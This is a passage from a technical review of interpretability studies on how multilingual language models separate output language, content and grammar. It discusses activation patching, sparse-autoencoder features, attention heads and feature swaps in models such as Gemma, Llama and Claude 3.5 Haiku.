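| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Depending on the pairing, 68 to 94 per cent of the answers were in English. The shuffled donor, taken from a different sentence, did as well as the matched one, so the transplanted state does not supply the content at this depth. Any content must come from the recipient's own tokens, as it did when Llama 2 answered "limone".

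The evidence that the language switches is much stronger than the evidence that the model still translates the content of the recipient's sentence accurately. Any English text shares some letter sequences with an English reference, so part of the gain would appear even if the meaning were wrong. On xCOMET-XL, which is meant to measure accuracy of meaning, the gain at layer 16 was only 0.18 to 0.19. This may be partly because 500 of the 980 sentences come from the Kashmiri-to-Chinese pairing, and Gemma translates poorly from Kashmiri.

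### Content from layer 17

To isolate content, Qian and Scherrer used the seven pairings in which donor and recipient share an output language. At layer 16, matched and shuffled donors differed by 0.43 chrF++ points over 1,403 sentences. At layer 17, they differed by 4.43 points. The matched donor now improved the translation by 1.8 points, while the shuffled donor made it worse, as expected if its state had begun to carry the wrong sentence. In the pairings with English donors, the matched donor also began to outperform the shuffled one at layer 17, one layer after the switch to English.

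The improvement is small, possibly because the transplant directly affects only the first token. A state that contains only the first word of a good translation could produce this improvement.

A second test used Belebele, a benchmark with the same passages and four-option questions in many languages. The researchers took 943 cases that Gemma got wrong in one language and right in another. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17, and eventually to 0.87. With the shuffled and mean donors, it levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24, about as good as guessing. These controls are important because the cases were chosen for their wrong answers, and accuracy without a transplant was only 0.10. Any donor that merely made the model guess would have raised accuracy.

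The answer to a Belebele question is a letter, however, and the right letter is the same in every language. After a transplant at layer 17, the model gave the donor's answer in 80 per cent of cases, up from 30 per cent at layer 16. The transplanted state may therefore contain a finished "B" and nothing about the passage. The result shows when the answer reaches the last token, but it provides no evidence of a shared concept. Qian and Scherrer say in their abstract that English also comes before content in the reading task. This result cannot confirm that order, because a letter is not in English or Hindi and there is no switch of language to observe.

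Nonesung, Siwathammarat and colleagues (2026), in *Changing the Script Is Not Recovering the Answer*, show that patching in a state from the same question in another language (a matched donor) can give misleading results. They studied three models that answer questions about images of text. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 0.905 in English and 0.338 in Thai. When they replaced the final-layer state of the last token in a Thai run with its matched English donor, 43 per cent of the earlier failures at least partly matched the correct English answer. With a state from a different English question, only 4.4 per cent did, and none matched exactly, although most of the output was still in Latin script (61 per cent of characters, compared with 76 per cent for the matched donor). The matched donor had therefore supplied most of the recovered answers, so the improvement does not show that the model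 knew them but could not express them in Thai.

### Other target languages at layers 22 to 24

When the donor asks for a language other than English, the output mostly switches later, at layers 22 to 24, and much less often. These are the highest shares of outputs in the donor's language at any layer:

| Recipient asks for | Donor asks for | Outputs in the donor's language |
|---|---|---|
| Khmer | Chinese | 44% |
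| Khmer | Hindi | 42% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | Swedish | 12% |
| Ukrainian | Russian | 8% |

For the close relatives, that is about 18 of 148 sentences and 12 of 151. An onset layer based on so few switches is uncertain. The design may also miss effects in these pairs. Ukrainian and Russian translations can begin with the same token, and from the second token onwards the model can read the recipient's label and its five Ukrainian examples without interference. A transplant could therefore make Russian briefly more likely without changing the finished sentence.

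Recipient prompts for Kashmiri are an exception. Gemma's Kashmiri translations average only 0.13 on xCOMET-XL, and all four donors switch the output at layer 17, including the donors for Russian and Ukrainian. Information about a language other than English can evidently affect the output by then if the competing instruction is weak. For other recipients, the switch begins at layers 22 to 24, perhaps because later layers can no longer restore the recipient's language from that point, as in the hypothetical model with +1 and +3.

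### The same order in two other models

Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments with Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B. The first two differences in the table are in points of chrF++:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Onset of the switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Onset of content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Onset of other target languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |
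| Matched minus shuffled donor, at the switch to English | −0.02 | +0.95 | +0.74 |
| Matched minus shuffled donor, at the onset of content | +4.43 | +3.63 | +2.06 |
| Reading accuracy at the final layer, matched / shuffled | 0.87 / 0.27 | 0.99 / 0.25 | 0.98 / 0.23 |

The order is the same in all three models. In Llama the first two stages are harder to separate, because the switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor already has a small advantage at layer 13 (1.6 per cent of the total effect, compared with 13 per cent at layer 14). The third stage has the weakest evidence, because the onsets for other target languages come from the Nynorsk–Swedish and Ukrainian–Russian pairings, in which few outputs switch.

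### A switch without features, and features without a switch

The mean-difference donor shows that a single direction can switch the output to English. Qian and Scherrer next asked whether a few recognisable features make up that direction. Let $r$ be the average donor state minus the average recipient state, and let the columns of $X_k$ be the directions of the $k$ highest-ranked features from a sparse autoencoder. The share of $r$ that these features can account for is

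$$R_k^2 = 1 - \min_{\beta}\frac{\lVert r - X_k\beta\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

where $\beta$ contains the best weight for each feature. With 50 features, the share was 0.80 at layer 13, fell to 0.48 at layer 15 and 0.54 at layer 16, and recovered to 0.76 at layer 17. The direction is thus hardest to build from features at the layers where it begins to switch the output. Doubling the number of features raised the value at layer 15 only to 0.54.

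The researchers also intervened on features directly. To select them, they checked which texts activated each candidate most strongly, and kept three to seven features per layer. They then removed the features for the recipient's language, added those for English, or did both. These changes left the output at its usual 0 to 5 per cent English, whereas whole-state donors and the mean difference raised it to between 76 and 97 per cent. The result was the same with larger sets of up to 100 features, four times the strength and a smaller dictionary.

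Closely related languages show the opposite pattern. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features capture most of the direction between Ukrainian and Russian, and likewise between Nynorsk and Swedish, but patching either the features or the whole state changes the output little. Qian and Scherrer infer that a language signal can be sparse without being causally effective at the last token, and that the reverse is also possible. The first claim is well supported for this position, because transplants there can work: a donor prompt for English output still switches 76 per cent of outputs at layer 24. They describe this as a comparison with everything else held fixed, but the recipient's output language in that pairing is Chinese, which may be easier to replace with English than Ukrainian is with Russian.

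The second half depends on the autoencoder, which reproduces a state only approximately. Its quality is

$$1 - \frac{\lVert \hat h - h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of the state $h$. The values are 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma, 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama. Interventions on features cannot reach whatever the reconstruction misses. With Qwen the features also failed to produce English, but so much of the state was missing that this says little. With Llama the researchers found no feature that was specific to one language and did not run the test. Even in Gemma the error could matter. If the English direction were a fifth as long as the whole state, a systematic error of 10 per cent could hide half its length.

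The choice of features is another possible reason for the failure. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes what activates a feature from what the feature does to the output, and finds that only the effect on the output predicts successful steering. Qian and Scherrer checked their features by what activates them. The autoencoder itself may also be inadequate. In *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), autoencoders trained on multilingual text gave better control over the output language of Gemma 2 9B than otherwise identical ones trained only on English.

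Features can change the output language under other conditions. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, changed one feature at one layer of Gemma 2 9B while it continued English prompts. With the best feature and layer, 98 per cent of the continuations were in Chinese, 94 per cent in Japanese, 89 per cent in Spanish and 85 per cent in French. These interventions moved the model out of English, mostly in its later layers, whereas the failed ones tried to move Gemma 3 into English halfway through. The negative result therefore applies to that switch in that model with those features, and does not show that output language in general lacks a sparse representation.

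The features also provide separate evidence for the content stage. Qian and Scherrer removed from each matched donor state the features that were active in only some sentences. This raised chrF++ by 4.6 points at layer 16, but lowered it by 3.6 points at layer 17 and 18.5 at layer 28. Removing an equal amount of randomly chosen features was far more harmful, so the change at layer 17 comes from which features were removed, not how much was removed.

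### Is English a default?

"Default" suggests that the model favours English whatever language the prompt asks for. The transplants alone do not show this, because the donor prompts that switched the output to English all asked for English.

Adding the mean difference switches the output, which rules out the simplest version, in which every prompt carries the same English signal at layer 16. Subtracting the average recipient state from the average donor state cancels everything they have in common, so the difference would not contain a shared English signal, and adding it could not switch the output. In one pairing, both prompts have Chinese input and differ only in asking for English or Nynorsk, and the output switches at about the same depth as in the other pairings. The state must therefore already depend on the requested language, at least enough to distinguish English from something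 else.

Two explanations remain. English may be an instruction like any other, except that it transfers easily. Or English may be the model's default, which a signal in the recipient's state suppresses. If the donor's state lacks that signal, the model would return to English after the transplant.

Qian and Scherrer use the logit lens to support the idea of a default. In prompts for translation from English into Nynorsk, common English words rise from 1 per cent of the probability at layer 16 to 47 per cent at layer 22, then almost disappear. When the output language is Russian, Cyrillic stays at 5 to 10 per cent until layer 23. However, the English words could come from the English sentence in the prompt. The plain lens is also known to favour English. In Llama 3.1, one of the three models in the study, Bayazit and colleagues found that the lens still pointed strongly to English at depths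 where clusters of hidden states already pointed to the languages of the task.

Other lens studies avoid English input and find other languages as well as English in the middle layers. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) had models translate words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. Of the correct answers that were readable in the middle layers in a language other than the target, 48.5 per cent were in English for Llama 3.1 and 30.7 per cent for Aya 23. Most of the others were in well-resourced languages. The preferred language also seems to depend on the training data. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) reports that a model trained on Japanese and English showed mostly Japanese in its middle layers when it repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese text.

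Disabling the parts of a model that select a language tests the fallback more directly. When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads most important for output language in Gemma 3 12B, translations into English stayed in English, but translations into other languages mixed several languages within a sentence. Output in English therefore depends less on these heads, but the model did not simply revert to English without them. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), disabling neurons that move Llama 3 8B towards its output language often produced gibberish. When the text was coherent, it was sometimes in a language close to that of the input, such as Chinese for a Japanese question.

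German could help decide between the two explanations. Qian and Scherrer describe the early switch as one to English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script, but German is the only such language besides English, and it is the donor language in only one pairing, with Chinese as the recipient's language. An early switch to German would favour the explanation that the instruction transfers easily. However, when the two languages use different scripts, Qian and Scherrer date the switch by script, so they would count an answer in either English or German. Most outputs at the best layer were German, but that layer may be later than layer 16. If the answers at layer 16 were in English, which neither prompt asked for, the model would be defaulting to English.

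A cleaner test would use a donor prompt that names no output language, like the one that Dumas and colleagues labelled only A and B. If patching in its state at layer 16 turned a Chinese answer into English, the switch to English would not depend on an instruction. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) measures something similar without patching. It compares the probability of English tokens with that of Hindi, Spanish, French or German tokens in the first three steps after a prompt that only weakly indicates a language. English tokens were more probable than those of each of the other four languages, which is evidence that models write in English by default, but not that this default arises at a particular layer.

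## Whether word order and grammar belong to the language or to the content

So far, this report has treated the output language as one variable, with a value such as French or Dutch, although French and English differ in grammar as well as vocabulary. French puts most adjectives after the noun, for example, so "green car" becomes "voiture verte". To translate the phrase, a model has to determine its syntax (its order and form), its surface language (which language's vocabulary it uses) and its lexical content (which words it contains, here those for "green" and "car").

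### Word order before vocabulary

*Separating Syntax from Language* tests whether a transplant can change word order without changing the surface language. In normal text the language determines the order, so the researchers stop each prompt just before a point where the two output languages continue with different kinds of word. In the "green car" and "red chair" example, the French recipient prompt ends with "J'ai vu la" and the Dutch donor prompt with "Ik zag de". The next word is a noun in French and an adjective in Dutch, so the model's next word shows its order, vocabulary and content at once.

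There are eight possible combinations, and Llama 3 8B produces four of them as the transplant moves up through the layers. Before the switches to Dutch and to the donor's content, there is one in word order alone:

| Layer of the transplant | Most likely next word | Word order | Surface language | Lexical content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 14 | "voiture" (car) | French | French | green car |
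| 14–16 | "verte" (green) | Dutch | French | green car |
| 17–18 | "groene" (green) | Dutch | Dutch | green car |
| 19 and above | "rode" (red) | Dutch | Dutch | red chair |

"Verte" is wrong for both prompts. It describes the recipient's car in French, but it appears where the adjective would go in Dutch. At layer 14, then, the donor's state already determines what kind of word comes next, but not yet its language. This result is narrower than "word order" suggests, because the state may specify only that an adjective comes next, not the order of the rest of the phrase.

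The experiment used Llama 3 8B, Aya Expanse 8B and mGPT 1.3B with three sets of sentences. The largest set has 197 noun phrases in eight languages, of which French, Italian and Vietnamese put the noun first. Another contrasts English, Chinese and Russian, which put the verb before the object, with Japanese and Turkish, which put the verb after the object. The smallest, with 31 sentences, contrasts English "has to sleep" with Turkish, where "sleep" comes first. In eight of the nine combinations of model and sentence set, the effect on word order peaked at the earliest layer, followed by the effect on language and then the effect on content. The exception was Llama 3 on the verb and object set, where the effects on word order and language both peaked at layer 14.

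In the noun-phrase tests, the requested language was always noun-first in the recipient prompt and adjective-first in the donor prompt. A transplant might therefore have only damaged the instruction to answer in French, leaving the model to fall back on English order. The tests on sentences with verbs and objects make this explanation less likely, because the researchers ran them in both directions. In Aya Expanse, the answer that differed only in word order gained about as much when the donor language put the object first (9 percentage points) as when it put the verb first (10 points).

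The logit lens gives similar evidence without an intervention. When Llama 3 translates "den roten Apfel" from German into French, its middle layers favour the English noun "apple" over "red". When it translates from French into German, they favour "red". The lens has a known bias towards English, but that cannot explain the preference for the noun, since English and German both put the adjective first. The English words in the middle layers apparently follow the order of the output language.

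### The attention heads that respond to order

The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. In the layer where word order switches (14 in Llama 3, 15 in Aya Expanse and 11 in mGPT), they transplanted the output of one head at a time and compared its effect with that of the average head:

$$R(h,t) = \frac{P(t \mid \text{patch } h)}{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h_i \in H} P(t \mid \text{patch } h_i)}$$

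Here $t$ is a possible next word and $H$ is the set of heads in the layer. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, a single head had a ratio above 1 for every next word that fit the donor's word order, and the ratios reached about 3 to 5. In mGPT the effect was weaker and spread over several heads. The two strongest had ratios of about 1.4 and 1.3, and the stronger one also favoured the donor's language. A head with a high ratio can still have a small effect, because tripling a small probability can leave it small.

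Another test separates word order from language. In prompts for translation from English into French, the researchers replaced the head's output with its average over translations into another language, such as Vietnamese, which is noun-first like French, or German, which is adjective-first. The balance between nouns and adjectives shifted more when the two languages differed in word order, while the balance between languages hardly changed. Replacements between languages with the same order are a useful control because they disturb the head just as much. However, the shifts were small, less regular in Aya Expanse, and absent in both larger models when the recipient's output language was German.

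The head's average outputs were no more similar between languages with the same word order than between other languages. *Separating Syntax from Language* concludes that these heads serve the same function across languages but don't share a pattern of activation. Word order could also occupy one direction among many that differ between languages, and comparing whole vectors would miss it.

### A number direction from English in Spanish sentences

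The output language determines word order, but grammatical number usually comes from the content. If a sentence is about several engineers, its translation needs a plural verb in every language that marks the plural on verbs.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, examined how Gemma 2B, a small Google model, makes the verb agree with its subject. They used pairs such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager has" and "The executives that embarrassed the manager have". Patching showed that one attention head in layer 13 has the largest effect on the choice of verb form. Its outputs for singular and plural subjects differ mainly along one direction. A neuron in the same layer responds to this direction and promotes forms such as "are" and "were" for plurals, and "is" and "has" for singulars. The same head was also the most important in Spanish.

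They computed this direction from 50 English examples, scaled it to the size of the head's output, and used it to steer that output in Spanish sentences. Adding the direction changed the model's preference from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting it did the reverse. In one sentence with a singular subject, the ten most likely next words included "era", "es" and "fue" (was, is and was) before the intervention. Afterward, these were gone and the list included "son" and "eran" (are and were). The other likely words were mostly the same, so the model still continued in Spanish.

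This was early causal evidence that two languages can share a grammatical variable, though it came from one model and two languages that both mark number on the verb. Agreement was also only partly shared, since a neuron in layer 17 promoted plural verbs in several languages other than English and contributed more to the Spanish answers than to the English ones.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, extended the idea to tense and gender, using sparse-autoencoder features from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. For some grammatical properties, up to half of the 32 most influential features were the same across languages. One feature was influential in all 15 sampled languages with grammatical gender. By setting a single feature to a high value during translation between English, French, German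 and Turkish, the researchers could often change, for example, present tense to past without changing number or gender. Some attempts failed or produced nonsense, and the values often had to be higher than any the model normally reaches. The autoencoders' training text was also mostly English, which may have favoured features shared with English over features specific to other languages.

### More languages, and the role of similarity

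In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (August 2026), Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues tested four models on three grammatical phenomena in 15 languages, although not every language has all three. The phenomena were number agreement, the gender of pronouns ("Mary lied because she") and questions inside sentences. In the last case, "I know what she saw" is complete, but "I know that she saw" still needs an object.

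For each language, they trained a direction $a$ of length 1 so that exchanging only this component between two sentences would change the next word. With $b$ for the recipient's state and $s$ for the donor's, the intervention is

$$b \leftarrow b + (s\cdot a - b\cdot a)\,a$$

They then applied a direction learned in one language, such as English, to pairs of sentences in another, such as Bulgarian. Both states came from Bulgarian sentences, and only the direction came from English. If the intervention still switched the Bulgarian verb between singular and plural, the two languages had to share at least part of that direction.

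Directions transferred between languages significantly better than the controls did. One control paired the same sentences with unrelated next words, and another applied a direction for one phenomenon to a different phenomenon. A trained direction may use a dormant pathway, but a direction that relied on peculiarities of English sentences would be less likely to work in Bulgarian.

Transfer was also stronger between languages with more similar grammar, as measured with a database of syntactic features. This held at all nine sentence positions the researchers analysed, three for each phenomenon. Language family alone was a poor predictor of which languages behaved alike. The cause remains uncertain, because languages with similar grammar also tend to have related words and shared tokens. Shared tokens cannot be the whole explanation, since directions also transferred between languages with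 different scripts.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, had found a similar gradient without cross-language interventions. In Gemma 3 4B, the units that responded most to agreement errors overlapped by 72 per cent between Serbo-Croatian and Czech, but not at all between Tamil and Breton.

A result from October 2026 supports the idea that languages share grammatical representations but casts doubt on the idea that they share less as the distance between them grows. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained a classifier for each of 17 languages to distinguish correct from incorrect agreement in the 1.7-billion-parameter version of XGLM, then used the classifier's direction as a steering vector in the other languages. In 223 of 272 ordered pairs, this strengthened the model's preference for the correct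 sentence more than a random direction did. The advantage seemed to shrink with distance between the languages, and the trend was significant if all 272 pairs counted as independent ($p = 0.0006$). But the pairs came from only 17 languages, and when Rahbar treated the languages as the independent units, the trend was no longer significant ($p = 0.155$).

Rahbar's classifiers also did no better than chance in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, among the most distant languages in the sample, so poor transfer from these languages may mean only that the experimenter failed to find their directions. Boguraev and colleagues' statistical model allows for differences between individual languages, so the objection about counting pairs affects their result less. Rahbar's directions also separate correct from incorrect sentences rather than singular from plural, so the two studies do not test quite the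 same variable. The evidence that languages share grammatical directions is therefore stronger than the evidence that similarity determines how much they share.

### Grammar that only some languages need

Languages also differ in whether they mark a grammatical property at all. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, patched individual attention heads while models conjugated verbs in 29 languages. The important heads were similar across the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, but much less similar between those languages and the four without such changes, including Swedish. English falls in between, because in the present tense usually only the third-person singular has its own ending. When the prompt involved that form ("speaks"), the important heads in English were more similar to those in the conjugating languages. Whether languages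 share heads thus seems to depend on the grammatical operation a word requires as well as on the language. However, all the prompts were conjugation exercises, and the models might use other heads for natural sentences.

English verbs change form in the past tense, while Chinese verbs do not. In *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the small model Qwen2-0.5B completed sentences such as "Now I visit. Yesterday I also visited" in both languages. Some attention heads that copy the verb were important in both languages, while a head that promotes past-tense forms was often active only in English. When the researchers disabled the per-token parts of the last few layers, the share of cases in which the correct word was the top prediction fell from 58 to 18 per cent in English and from 25 to 24 per cent in Chinese. The low starting point makes the Chinese result less informative,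 but the difference suggests that the model uses shared parts to find the verb and other parts to add the English ending.

### Why two parts are too few

Whether a grammatical property "belongs to the language" can mean two things. The output language may determine its value, or the model may handle it with parts that it uses only for that language. The two need not coincide:

| Property | What determines its value | Parts of the model involved |
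|---|---|---|
| Word order | Output language | In two models, a head with a similar role in several languages |
| Number of the subject | Content | A direction that works across languages |
| Past-tense ending | Content, if the output language marks tense | Late layers that matter for English but hardly for Chinese |

The two-part hypothesis treats a state as the sum of a concept and a language, which leaves no separate place for grammatical number or word order. Languages share number, as they share concepts, but an experimenter can change it without changing the noun or the language. Word order depends on the output language, yet a transplant can change it before the vocabulary changes. Number could be a third term in the sum, since adding a direction is enough to change it. Nobody has yet shown that a common direction would do the same for word order.

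Experiments with questions that mix two languages suggest a similar distinction on the input side. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared English questions containing Korean words with Korean questions containing English words, and did the same for eight other languages. On average, the hidden states were closer to those for the question written entirely in the language that supplied the grammar. But when the researchers kept the words and changed only their order, the language of the words determined which single-language version the hidden states were closer to, and the grammar affected only how much closer. These similarity measurements do not show that the model uses vocabulary and word order separately.

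### How large the word-order effect is

One could reply that the effects on syntax are too small to justify a separate stage. The table gives the largest average gain, in percentage points, for an answer with the donor's word order but the recipient's language and content. The brackets give the layer where this gain peaked and the layer where the gain for the donor's word order and language together peaked.

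| Sentences | mGPT 1.3B | Aya Expanse 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and noun | 2 (7, 12) | 10 (11, 19) | 9 (14, 16) |
| Verb and object | 0 (7, 12) | 7 (15, 16) | 8 (14, 14) |
| "Has to" and main verb | 0 (7, 12) | 6 (18, 19) | 5 (15, 16) |

Changing the language as well produced gains of 11 to 52 points in the two larger models. For mGPT, two of the three word-order effects round to zero, so the layer at which they peak means little. *Separating Syntax from Language* still counts them among the eight combinations that follow the sequence. In three of the remaining combinations, the peaks are only one layer apart. The average gains for "has to" come entirely from patching with a Turkish donor, which produced gains of 10 to 12 points, while patching with a Turkish recipient produced none.

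In a check on 27 natural sentences, the gains were 9 points in Aya Expanse and 4 in Llama 3. In mGPT, the word-order answer never gained.

The probabilities might be small even if word order is a separate variable, because "J'ai vu la verte" is an unusual way to begin the French sentence, and the later layers can still use "J'ai vu la" to steer the model back to a noun. Averaging over language pairs may lower the peak further, as it may have done for "limone". In the French and Dutch example, "verte" became Llama 3's most likely answer. In Aya Expanse, however, order and vocabulary switched together at layer 15 for the same two languages, and the French adjective never became likely.

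## Swapping operation, operand and language inside one sentence

The question "What is the opposite of small?" combines an operation (give the opposite), an operand ("small") and an output language (English). In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed each part separately in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced only groups of features, whereas the experiments on translation and factual recall, which have the same three parts, mostly replaced whole hidden states.

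They used three prompts with the same meaning:

| Language | Prompt | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | The opposite of "small" is " | "large" |
| French | Le contraire de "petit" est " | "grand" |
| Chinese | “小”的反义词是” | 大 |

As in the factual prompts, no label names the output language.

### Attribution graphs

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. It has 30 million features across all layers. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows which features were active and how much each contributed to other features and to the next word. The researchers prune the features with little influence and group the rest by meaning, by hand.

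The three graphs look similar. Features for small size are active at the adjective, and features for antonyms are active at the final quotation mark. Both lead to a group of features that promotes words for LARGE in several languages. Other features are specific to one language. For example, some respond to a quotation mark in a French context and activate a group that promotes the French word.

A graph is only a hypothesis about the model, because the transcoder approximates the model imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed the activations of feature groups in the original model and looked at its answers. They had finalized the groups and labels before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

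The table shows the three swaps. It gives strengths as multiples of normal activation, first for the features the researchers suppressed and then for those they inserted.

| Swap | Where | Strengths | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym to synonym | Last token, middle layers | −5, +6 | "little" | "min", the start of "minuscule" | Chinese for "tiny" |
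| Small to hot | The adjective, early layers | −0.5, +1.5 | "cold" | "f", the start of "froid" | Chinese for "cold" |
| One language to another | Last token, first few layers | −5, +6 | Chinese for "big" | "big" | "grand" |

### From antonym to synonym

In the middle layers, the antonym features activate at the last token before the model gives an opposite. The researchers found a similar group of synonym features at the same depth in the English prompt *A synonym of "small" is "*. In each of the three prompts, they suppressed the antonym features and inserted the synonym features.

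The model answered in the language of each sentence even though the inserted features came from an English prompt, so the operation can change without changing the language. Fierro and colleagues had found something similar when they replaced the state from a Spanish prompt with the one from "France's capital is" and the answer did not become English. The feature swap is more specific because it leaves the rest of the state at the last token unchanged.

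After the swap, the features that promote words for LARGE fell to between 0 and 20 per cent of their normal activation. The features for small size and for the quotation mark stayed at 100 per cent. These features belong to earlier tokens or earlier layers, which a change at this point cannot affect, so their stability is not evidence of a clean separation.

The synonym and antonym features do not point in opposite directions, even though their functions are opposite. The directions that activate them all have positive inner products with each other, and the directions they add to the model's state are at most slightly opposed. Pushing the antonym features below zero is therefore not the same as activating the synonym features. The swap did both at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

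The strength of the intervention is a more serious concern. The synonym overtook the antonym only when the inserted features were about four times as active as in the synonym prompt, and the researchers used six times. This threshold was similar in all three languages, which suggests that the features have a similar effect in each. But at six times the normal activation, the swap may work through units that are normally inactive, which is the risk Grant and colleagues described.

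### From small to hot

For the second swap, the researchers used an English prompt with "hot" in place of "small". Of the many features that respond to these two words, they selected those with the most influence on the answer, which represent size for "small" and heat for "hot". They then replaced the size features with the heat features at "small", "petit" or 小.

The model answered with the opposite of "hot" in the language of the sentence, so later layers must have applied the operation to the inserted operand. Dumas and colleagues had made a similar change at "citron" by replacing the model's entire internal state at that word, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku, inserting a group of features for heat was enough.

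This swap is better evidence of normal processing than the synonym swap, because 1.5 times the normal activation is much closer to the usual range. It also tests whether the parts are separate, because the antonym features are at a later token and in later layers, where the change could have affected them. The diagrams in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* show that the operation and language groups stayed at 99 to 110 per cent of their normal activation, while the groups for LARGE fell to 12 per cent or less.

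In the English donor prompt, "The opposite of" comes before "hot", so the state at "hot" might already contain some information about COLD. This would be a problem if the whole state were transplanted, but it is less of one here because the selected features represent heat. The Chinese prompt also helps, because its adjective comes before the word for "antonym". The inserted features therefore work whether the operation comes before or after the adjective.

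The swap covers only one aspect of each word's meaning. "Small" and "petit" may share a feature for size and still differ in other ways, such as which nouns they usually describe. Finding the right opposite does not depend on those differences.

### From one language to another

The language features are active at the last token in the first few layers. Some respond to an opening quotation mark in a particular language, and others to the beginning of a document in that language. The researchers suppressed the features for the original language and inserted those for another. They report one language swap for each prompt, from English to Chinese, Chinese to French and French to English.

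The answer still meant LARGE each time, so changing the language preserved the operation and the operand. The separation inside the model was cleaner in two of the three runs. When the French prompt switched to English and the Chinese prompt to French, only one group's activation fell sharply, to 18 and 25 per cent of normal respectively. When the English prompt switched to Chinese, the activation of three groups fell, to between 39 and 76 per cent. At least one of these groups is shared between the languages, so this swap also weakened part of the common pathway.

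The early change worked, even though Dumas and colleagues could transplant the last-token state of Llama 2 7B up to layer 11 without affecting the answer. The two experiments used different interventions as well as different models. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but can write to all later ones, and Lindsey and colleagues hold the changed activations fixed up to a chosen layer. "Early" therefore describes where the model detects the language, while the change extends into later layers.

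### Active features and influential features

The groups that Lindsey and colleagues call multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. An active feature responds to the prompt, but it survives pruning only if it has enough influence on the answer. By this stricter measure, the three languages share just over a third of these features. Pruning uses a cut-off, so some of the other 17 may have just missed it in one language.

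The swaps show that features from an English prompt are sufficient to change a French or Chinese answer. But the French prompt may normally rely on some other features for the same purpose, so the swaps can't establish how much the normal processing overlaps across languages.

The graphs also leave out how the model gets from "small" to "large". The antonym features seem to contribute by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, but the method cannot explain this step because it copies the attention patterns from the original run and treats them as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues cite this as a concrete example of a weakness in their approach. The synonym swap, which they made in the original model, is still evidence that the antonym features affect the answer, but it does not explain how the model finds the right opposite.

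All nine answers come from variations on a single question. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs provide satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they selected their published cases from these successes. They reasonably describe the cases as proof that a mechanism exists, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them. Chou and colleagues measured success rates for language switches in Gemma but did not try to swap an operation or an operand.

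### English as the default output

In this circuit, the shared features for LARGE often have stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to the corresponding words in other languages. To produce "grand", the model depends more on additional features that promote the French word.

The English quotation mark has only a weak and mixed direct effect on the group for the English word. It works mainly by double inhibition, suppressing something that would suppress the English word. One English quotation-mark feature, for example, has its strongest negative connection to a feature that promotes words for LARGE in Romance languages such as French and makes them less likely in other languages, especially English.

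For example, suppose the shared features add 3 to the score for "large" and 1 to the score for "grand", while a feature for Romance languages subtracts 2 from "large" and adds 4 to "grand".

| Romance feature | Score of "large" | Score of "grand" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1 | 5 | "grand" |
| Inactive | 3 | 1 | "large" |

The English quotation mark only has to turn the Romance feature off, because the shared features already favour "large". The answer would also be "large" if the prompt gave no sign of its language and the Romance feature stayed inactive.

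Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model's middle layers use multilingual features, but that English is the default output. This is more moderate than the claim that the model thinks in English. It also fits one explanation of the early switch to English that Qian and Scherrer reported, in which a signal for another language normally suppresses the default.

The evidence that English is the default comes from connections in the graphs. The language swaps do not test this, because the researchers always inserted features for a new language when they suppressed the old ones. A direct test would suppress the French or Chinese features and insert nothing. If the model then answered "large", English would be the fallback for this question.

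### Feature overlap in translated texts

To find out whether shared features are common beyond short questions, Lindsey and colleagues measured how many features respond to both a paragraph and its translation. They used paragraphs on a wide range of topics, which Claude had translated into French and Chinese. For each layer, they recorded every feature that became active anywhere in a text. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the sets for two versions of a paragraph, the overlap is

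$$\frac{|F_A \cap F_B|}{|F_A \cup F_B|}$$

Feature overlap is the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one. Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages served as a baseline, since some features are active in almost any text.

The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and low at the beginning and end of the model. This fits the idea that the outer layers deal with the words of a particular language and the middle layers with meaning. But the overlap was far from complete. A value of 0.3, which is near the top of the scale in the published graphs, means that two translations share about 46 per cent of their active features if both activate the same number.

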